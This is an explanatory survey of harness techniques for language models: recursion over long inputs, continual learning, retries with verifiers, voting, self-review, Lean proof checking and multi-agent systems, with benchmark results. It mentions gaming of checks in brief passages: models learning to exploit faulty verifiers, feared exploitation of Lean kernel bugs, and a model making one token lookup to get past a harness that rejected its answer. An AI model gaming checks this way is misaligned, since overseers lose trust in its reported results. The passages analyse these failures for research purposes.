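GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input did not fit in its context window. Keyword retrieval helped there, since a few documents contain the answer, but it lowered the score on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line. Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks comes from keeping the input outside the window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the one-level recursive system on both when it had the input in a file.

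The OOLONG inputs fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so GPT-5 failed on OOLONG-Pairs even with the whole text available. Researchers call this decline on long inputs "context rot." The recursive design made the largest difference on OOLONG-Pairs, though that task has only 20 queries. OOLONG has 50, so each is worth two points.

A small model with this harness can beat a larger one without it. In an October 2025 blog post (copy on solve.it), Zhang and Khattab reported that GPT-5-mini in the recursive harness scored 34 points higher than plain GPT-5 on OOLONG questions with 132,000 tokens of input, at nearly the same cost. With 263,000 tokens, the lead was 15 points. The size of the lead is uncertain because the post's figures imply that plain GPT-5 scored about 30 on the shorter inputs, while the later paper gives 44. In the paper, even a recursive system with GPT-5 as its main model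 leads plain GPT-5 by only 12 points.

More levels of recursion do not help every model. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 to 26 with a second level, which they attribute to syntax errors that spread to the inner calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and much higher token use.

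The method can also lower performance when the main model divides the problem badly. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long chains of dependent problems, the recursive harness raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 39% to 51% but lowered its mathematics score from 26% to 6%. Hints on how to split up the problems raised the mathematics score to 32% and the overall score to 66%, but they also made the harness task-specific.

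*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to expect recursion to beat summaries on some problems. It proves that any computable problem has a recursive solution in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than ordinary step-by-step generation. No method that works within a single sequence, including summarization, can match this in general. As with the theorems about transformers, the proof does not show that a trained model will find the right way to divide a problem.

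### Notes and learning on the job

All these methods leave the weights unchanged. Patel argues that this prevents models from doing most office jobs, because employees are useful mainly for what they learn from practice and their own mistakes. Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave. The teacher gives each new student notes on what went wrong before, but nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

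Patel bases the argument on more than a hundred hours spent building tools for the podcast with mid-2025 models. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed the model the new version, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Edward Yang's *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (2026) makes a related argument about software. A newly hired senior engineer starts by reading code, talking to colleagues and taking on small tasks. Yang considers three ways to give a model the same background. Someone can write it all into the prompt, but would have to do so again for every project. Someone can tell the model how to gather the information, though some of it may be available only through conversations with people. Or the model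 can learn by working on the project, which may take as long as it takes a person, because experience of releasing a feature comes only from releasing one. Yang expects progress on longer tasks to change abruptly once those tasks need more context than a harness can supply during the task.

The reply is that notes and long inputs are enough for much of this work. A clerk can write down the two-day rule, the exceptions for particular customers and the courier's phone number. The saxophone example also favours Patel's argument more than most examples would, because playing is a physical skill and most office work already produces text. Patel's experience with the rewritten paragraph suggests that a harness could preserve part of the improvement by keeping such examples in the input. The reply is weaker for judgement that people cannot easily put into words, such as the clerk's sense of which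 courier's excuses to believe.

Testing whether a system learns requires tasks from which it can learn something new. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many memory benchmarks consist of questions about a finished history, so they test recall. Evidence of learning has to show that feedback improved the system's later work, compared with a suitable control.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) comes close to this. It gives agents sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, database queries and demand forecasting. The tasks in each field share a structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that an agent can discover as it goes. Snorkel AI, which publishes the leaderboard, compares each system with a version of itself that starts every task afresh. With $R_m$ for the score with memory, $R_0$ for the score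 without it and $R^*$ for a reference ceiling, the normalized gain is

$$G = \frac{R_m - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

The best system reached 25.4%, or about a quarter of the possible improvement. So systems with fixed weights can learn from experience, but in these tests they learned far less than they could have. On most tasks, leaving earlier work in the context window beat dedicated memory systems, which often stored false generalizations or outdated beliefs. That advantage lasts only while the earlier work fits in the window. Better storage may not be enough, since the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* often ignored evidence they had just retrieved.

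The benchmark's first round included no system that updates its weights, so it cannot show whether such a system would learn more. In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that a human-level version might take another five to ten years. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to model once and for all.

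## Checking, voting and retrying: when loops remove errors

A harness can run the model again, compare several answers, or pass each answer to a verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. These loops can turn an unreliable model into a very reliable system if the harness can detect some difference between right and wrong answers.

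### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates compound over a long task, as with the running stock totals. If errors are independent and each step is 99% accurate, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. If the harness checks every step and repairs 90% of the errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With this check, a task can run to 1,000 steps before its success rate falls to 37%.

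This assumes that the check never turns a correct step into a wrong one. If it does this to one correct step in 200, the success rate over 100 steps falls to 55%.

### Retrying until something passes

If a verifier never makes mistakes, the harness can retry until an answer passes. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, $k$ attempts include a right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right 10% of the time succeeds within ten attempts 65% of the time and within 44 attempts 99% of the time.

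Most verifiers do make mistakes. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On each attempt, the model produces a right answer that passes with probability $pt$ and a wrong answer that passes with probability $(1-p)f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.1$, $t = 1$ and $f = 0.05$, this is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but 31% of the answers that pass are still wrong, because the formula does not depend on the number of attempts. To raise 69% to 99%, the verifier could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers. A better model also helps. If $p$ is 0.5, the original verifier gives 95%.

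Real workloads mix easy and hard problems, so retrying can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the model is right half the time on easy problems and 1% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each and the same verifier. After one attempt per problem, 87% of the accepted answers are right. If the harness retries until every problem has an accepted answer, only 56% are right, because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to most of the hard problems. Retrying solves more problems but also produces many more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a single attempt is better.

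Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The benchmark's tests acted as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were right. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the benchmark's tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of them, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Those models are now old, but the limit comes from the tests, so a newer model checked by the same weak tests has one too.

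Mathematics has a similar problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading and found a gap between the two that persisted no matter how many solutions the model generated. False positives, which are flawed solutions that automatic grading accepts, were more common on harder benchmarks.

A verifier can also fail by rejecting right answers. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project in which a small model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks. The agent running the project proposed switching to a larger model. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, so $t$ was zero and no model could have passed.

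### Why attempts fail together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely realistic. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems on the first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, ten attempts with a perfect verifier solve 65% of them. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, ten attempts still solve 10%. Most benchmarks fall between these two cases.

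Repeated attempts use the same weights and usually the same prompt, so a model that reads 03/04 as 4 March in the wholesaler's spreadsheet will probably do so again on the next run. The harness can make attempts less likely to fail in the same way by rewording the prompt, using a different model or passing back an error message.

Voting picks the most common of several answers, so it needs no verifier. It works when the most common answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested voting on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

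### A million moves without an error

Voting works best on small steps, where two correct answers are likely to match exactly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model wrote the next move and the resulting position. The harness collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

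The reliability of this rule follows from a short calculation. Take the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer wins with $r+k$ votes to $r$. That sequence of votes has probability $p^{r+k}(1-p)^r$. Exchanging right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^r(1-p)^{r+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever $r$ is, so the right answer wins with probability

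$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about nine times rarer. With $k = 6$, the harness picks a wrong move about once in 531,000 moves, or about twice in the full puzzle, so the chance of a perfect run is 14%. With $k = 8$, the error rate is about one in 43 million, and a full run succeeds about 98% of the time. Each move then takes about ten votes on average. Because the error rate falls exponentially with $k$, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

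Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training that made roughly one error in a thousand short replies. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would leave about one error in the run, and requiring three would leave one error in about a thousand runs. They chose three, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Some errors were still correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted and overlong replies reduced the number of such moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and gone in circles. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

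The harness was task-specific. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the run shows that a system can carry out a known method for a very long time, but not that it can find one. They acknowledge this limit and leave open whether important problems can be split up in this way. Code can already solve the Tower of Hanoi, so voting would be more useful for steps that code cannot handle, such as deciding whether an email is a complaint. On those steps, however, the model is more likely to make the same mistake in every vote.

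Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap sides, and also put the strategy in the prompt. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, o4-mini completed 76% of the runs. With 12 pieces it completed 16%, and with 13, none. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. On such moves, the formula shows that requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. If $p$ is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 4% with a lead of eight.

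These hard moves explain why GPT-5.2, with voting, completed every run with 14 pieces and 96% of those with 16, but none with 15 or 17. Length alone could not produce that pattern. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard moves by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever votes disagreed, since a wrong move often leads to a contradiction soon after. With this change, o4-mini completed 76% of the runs with 13 pieces, and GPT-5.2 completed all of those with 15. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote among several models might help.

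### Models that review their own answers

A harness can also prompt the model to review and revise its answer without outside feedback. The early results were poor. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise its answers to GSM8K problems and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their loops used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so they never revised an answer that was already right and could not lower the score. Another reported gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues moved instructions from the review prompt into the initial prompt.

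Models seemed to have more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could repair a mistake once they knew where it was.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for when a review pays off. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

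$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

A review that repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones would raise a model's accuracy by 18.5 percentage points if it started at 50%. It would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 95% by almost a point, because that model has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

Zhang tested 29 models with public weights. A review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. There were also large gains, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, even though the review changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. A starting score of 17% on grade-school problems suggests that the model could have done better with a different first prompt, as in the case Huang and colleagues described.

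Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy averaged 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to.

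Most of these errors were planted, however. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4–11% of them. So models may be unable to detect most of their real mistakes, and changing the prompt is unlikely to help with these.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median example contains 30 of them in one large set of reasoning data and 170 in another. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the gap by 76%. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of several models. All the models recovered from some of the errors, but only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy.

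Reasoning training seems to have improved models' first answers more than their ability to revise them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They located the first point at which a model stated an answer and counted everything after it as reflection. Over 90% of reflections only confirmed the previous answer. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens but added only 1.4–3.5 percentage points to accuracy. When the team trained two smaller models on solutions with more reflection, accuracy rose by about four percentage points, almost entirely because the first answers improved. This method misses corrections made before a model states any answer, such as abandoning a bad approach, so reasoning models probably correct themselves more than these figures suggest.

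A review helps most when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included SAT puzzles, where the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. They compared this with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and with Humanity's Last Exam. Each cell gives accuracy before and after one review:

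| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro on the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

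On SAT, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the other two benchmarks, it turned up to 13% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare the reviews with voting over the same number of responses, so some of the smaller gains may come from the extra computation.

A tool can sometimes check an answer that the model cannot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a program that tests whether the web links in a report work. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final reports were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

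### With and without an exact checker

Formal proof comes closest to having a perfect verifier. In the language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step without having to judge whether the argument is plausible. A model can therefore make thousands of bad attempts without making the one that passes less reliable.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Even one error per million lines would mean about 17 errors, any of which might be fatal. Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*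 (2026).

They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. The formal statement must match the intended theorem, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and several independent checkers must accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that test, a file could assume what it was supposed to prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran a second kernel, which accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the result.

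Because a proof checker is also software and can have bugs, Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). AI agents helped to find several bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026. Claude wrote one of the additional kernels under close human supervision, together with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Some users had feared that an agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try this unless asked.

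Most decisions in research have no such checker. Sun and colleagues collected 248 decisions, from 26 projects, in which senior researchers had overruled an AI agent's plan. They gave models the project's records up to each decision and had them choose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. No program could have checked in advance which plan would turn out better.

The best model chose the corrected plan 63.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the project. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases on which the models' answers had varied, so the effect of reconsidering is more informative. When the models first reviewed their choices, they corrected 422 wrong ones and made 302 right ones wrong, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. In a second review, they corrected 264 and made 305 right ones wrong,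 and accuracy fell to 42.3%. The models had no outside information to check their choices against, so further rounds mostly switched answers back and forth.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An exact checker establishes only the property it tests. Suppose the wholesaler's harness checks that every order on the model's list is late. An empty list passes, because it contains no order that is on time. The harness would also have to check that no late order is missing. Even then, if it uses the wrong definition of "late", a wrong list will pass both checks.

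Formal proofs have the same weakness in the statement of the theorem. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version compiles but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be worse, because the checker would accept an easy proof of the wrong statement.

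In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

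The Riemann proof avoided this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, where experts had examined it. By contrast, to confirm the statement of a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

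Software tests are more prone to this kind of failure because they cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. A harness that retries until the tests pass will accept a program that handles only the tested cases as readily as a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training can also carry the problem into a model's weights. Companies train reasoning models on solutions that passed a verifier, and if the verifier is faulty, a model may learn to exploit its faults instead of solving the task.

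## Several agents in one system: when more components help and when they hurt

The voting harness that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi called one model millions of times, but each call did one small job and ended. In a multi-agent system, each agent is a model running in its own loop with its own context window, and the agents send each other text. Often they all run the same model, so a second agent adds computation and an empty context window but no new knowledge.

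### Four arrangements and what each one loses

Suppose the wholesaler wants to compare the delivery terms in 40 supplier contracts. In Claude Code and Codex, a lead agent can split the job among eight subagents. It writes a brief for each one, they read five contracts each at the same time, and it receives their final reports. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), the expected advantages are speed and keeping detail out of the lead agent's context window. But the reports may omit details that matter. If one contract expires in March and the brief asked only about delivery times, the subagent will probably leave out the expiry date.

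Independent agents each do the whole job without communicating, so one agent's discovery cannot help the others. Software or another model then merges their answers. Merging by majority vote also discards a right answer that only one agent found.

In a fixed pipeline, one agent extracts the contract terms, another compares them and a third writes a recommendation. Each later agent receives the previous agent's output, usually without the contracts, so uncertainty about the terms can be lost. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

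In a debate, agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. They can share whole arguments this way, but they may abandon a right answer in order to agree. One study records a case in which a correct minority view disappeared as the agents criticized each other's answers.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the loss into a formula. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent would have in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$. Then

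$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of all the contracts does at least as well as an ideal reader of the reports, because it could write the reports itself and then reason from them. Real models are not ideal readers, and their accuracy falls on long inputs. Several agents should therefore help most when the material is too long or too messy for one.

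### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most time that dividing a job can save. If a share $p$ of the work splits evenly among $n$ agents and the rest has to happen in order, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

Suppose the contract comparison takes one agent ten hours, eight for reading and two for planning and reconciling the results. If only the reading can be split among agents, five agents need 2 + 8/5 = 3.6 hours and 20 agents need 2.4, but no number of agents can finish in under two. The first four extra agents save 6.4 hours, and the next 15 save only 1.2.

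The law leaves out the time spent on coordination. If the lead agent spends six minutes on each subagent's brief and report, the job takes 2 + 8/*n* + *n*/10 hours with *n* agents. It is then fastest with nine agents, at 3.8 hours, while 20 agents take 4.4 hours. The cost does not fall in either case, because the agents still do ten hours of work in total, plus the coordination.

### Gains on finance, losses on crafting

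Amdahl's law covers speed. To find out how the arrangement affects accuracy, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested one agent against four multi-agent arrangements on six benchmarks. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 260 configurations in all, and kept the tools and prompts the same. The fourth arrangement, a hybrid, adds direct messages between subagents to a lead agent. These are average success rates:

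| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with subagents | Best multi-agent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 35% | 63% | 63% (lead agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts in documents) | 32% | 32% | 35% (debate) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 66% (debate) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
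| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

In relative terms, the results range from a gain of 81% on finance to a loss of 70% for independent agents on PlanCraft. A financial question is easy to split, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The multi-agent system had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although all three could already see the inventory. It then used much of its budget on messages.

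Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but the multi-agent systems still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so some of the gain on finance may come from extra computation. The harness joined the independent agents' outputs together instead of having the agents vote, so the poor results for that arrangement are not evidence against voting.

The study's best-known result is that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The regression behind this threshold explains 37% of the variation in held-out results, and the table has exceptions on both sides. Debate helped on Workbench, where one agent already scored 63%, and a lead agent hurt performance on Terminal-Bench, where one agent scored 34%. Whether the work splits into independent parts looks like a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

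Part of the harm comes from poor design. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They sorted 14 types of failure into three groups: faulty system design, such as agents that repeat steps or lose the conversation's history; misalignment between agents, such as one that restarts the conversation; and inadequate checking of the result. Two design changes improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. A single agent can also repeat steps or lose its history, so the taxonomy doesn't show that the extra agents caused the failures.

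### Comparisons at equal cost

A team of agents makes many calls to a model, so comparing it with a single answer mixes the effect of teamwork with that of extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote over five answers 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about three points lower than the vote, which needs less computation.

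Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that drew several samples or had matched resources. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average probably understates how often multi-agent systems help.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather old model, debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. Because every agent reads the others' messages, a debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. Debate scored 56.7% and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

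The formula for self-review explains why debate can move accuracy in either direction. If each round repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of right ones, accuracy stops changing when $(1-a)r = ah$, which gives

$$a = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

If each round of revision corrects 20% of the agents' wrong answers ($r$) and makes 10% of their right answers wrong ($h$), their accuracy settles at about 67%. A group that starts at 50% therefore improves, while a group that starts at 80% gets worse. A verifier that blocks bad revisions lowers $h$ and so raises the final accuracy.

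Debate can fail even when each agent has different evidence, which should give it a clear advantage. In another test, five agents each had part of the evidence for choosing one of four candidates. After debating, they picked the right one 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five agents disclosed everything they alone knew in only 6% of cases.

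Tran and Kiela tested one agent and five multi-agent arrangements on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, debate 38.8% and a pipeline 37.9%. With 10,000, debate nearly matched the single agent (42.0% against 42.6%), but the pipeline reached only 38.7%. When the researchers replaced 70% of the input with random tokens, the pipeline did better than the single agent, as the theory allows.

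The advantage of using several agents also depends on how long the job is relative to the context window. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), their quality advantage over a single agent shrank from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context window grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with the 128,000-token window, several agents remained far ahead on jobs with 100 subtasks, where a single agent had to compress its record 240 times on average.

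The most recent evidence comes from programming. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex build whole programs from specifications, with and without permission to use subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and scored the programs on hidden tests. Subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

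On hard tasks, the gain from using a team of agents could be much larger. When rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the tests passing, while a team reached 77%. Part of the gap arose because the agents had a working copy of the original program to compare against, and the single agent stopped checking too early. When told to examine the original thoroughly first, the single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only two points.

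Lyu and colleagues also extended three hard tasks to as much as 20 hours of agent time. In these longer runs, the team did overtake the single agent at equal cost late in the run, unless the team's code broke. The single agent kept making small edits with little effect, and on one task it had put nearly all its code in one file. Restarting a single agent with an empty conversation made early progress faster, so some of a subagent's benefit comes from its fresh context and does not require a team.

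Two other studies are more favourable to teams. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four tasks. The single agent used its extra budget to reflect and revise, which is often a poor use of computation, so a vote among several attempts might have been a stronger baseline. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined data-analysis tasks on which GPT-5.5 often answered without looking anything up. When the harness rejected such answers, the model took one quick look and gave the same answer again. On one benchmark, 5% of these single-agent runs used the web, compared with 98% of runs with several agents. The team cost more, but forcing a single agent to act did not make it do the same work.

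### Taking components away

Extra tools, like extra agents, can make a system worse. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how the web-hosting company simplified an agent that answers employees' questions by querying a database. The published code lists 17 specialized tools in the old version and two in the new one, which run shell commands and database queries. With Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions, the new one succeeded on all five test queries, up from four, while average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds and token use fell by about 40%.

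One extra success in five is weak evidence of better accuracy, though the time saved is large. A shell can also do far more than the specialized tools it replaced, so removing them did not reduce what the system could do. Vercel adds that the change worked only because its data was already well documented.

A test by another company shows the limits of this approach. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal had agents answer questions about a collection of software issues. An agent that could query a database scored 100%, while one with only a shell scored 53% and used seven times as many tokens. The gap narrowed after the testers fixed slow commands and wrong reference answers. An agent with both tools was the most reliable because it checked its query results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the database agent.

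In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) systematically removed components from agents that had 24 hours and one graphics processor to build machine-learning programs for past competitions. Letting the model run code and edit files directly made by far the largest difference. On 14 competitions, an agent working in a single long session earned a medal 56% of the time. The rate was 45% when the agent was encouraged to delegate, 52% with three parallel agents, and 33% with three agents that could message each other.

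The messaging agents had produced a medal-winning entry in 53% of cases, so submitting the wrong entry accounted for much of their loss. The single session also matched or beat four elaborate published harnesses with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of those harnesses did better on average, which suggests that extra structure can partly make up for a weaker model.

### A ceiling or a cost curve

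None of these results sets a general limit on what adding components can achieve. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from one way of dividing a job, and a better division can let more of the work run in parallel. The information inequality compares a team with an ideal single reader, which may not exist for a job of millions of tokens. The 45% threshold is a regression estimate for models that companies have since replaced.

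In principle, an extra component cannot lower the best score a system could reach, because the system can leave it unused. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes this point about communication between agents. The losses measured in practice occur because budgets are limited and current models delegate, send messages and call tools when they would do better not to.

The evidence fits a pattern in which each additional component helps less and sometimes makes results worse. Cheaper components can change the balance between cost and performance. *Delegent* (2026) uses an expensive model to lead and small models on a local machine to do the routine work, which is meant to cut cost while maintaining performance. Better models change the balance more. On atlas, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol raised a single agent's score from 47% to 88%, a larger gain than came from using a team of the older agents.

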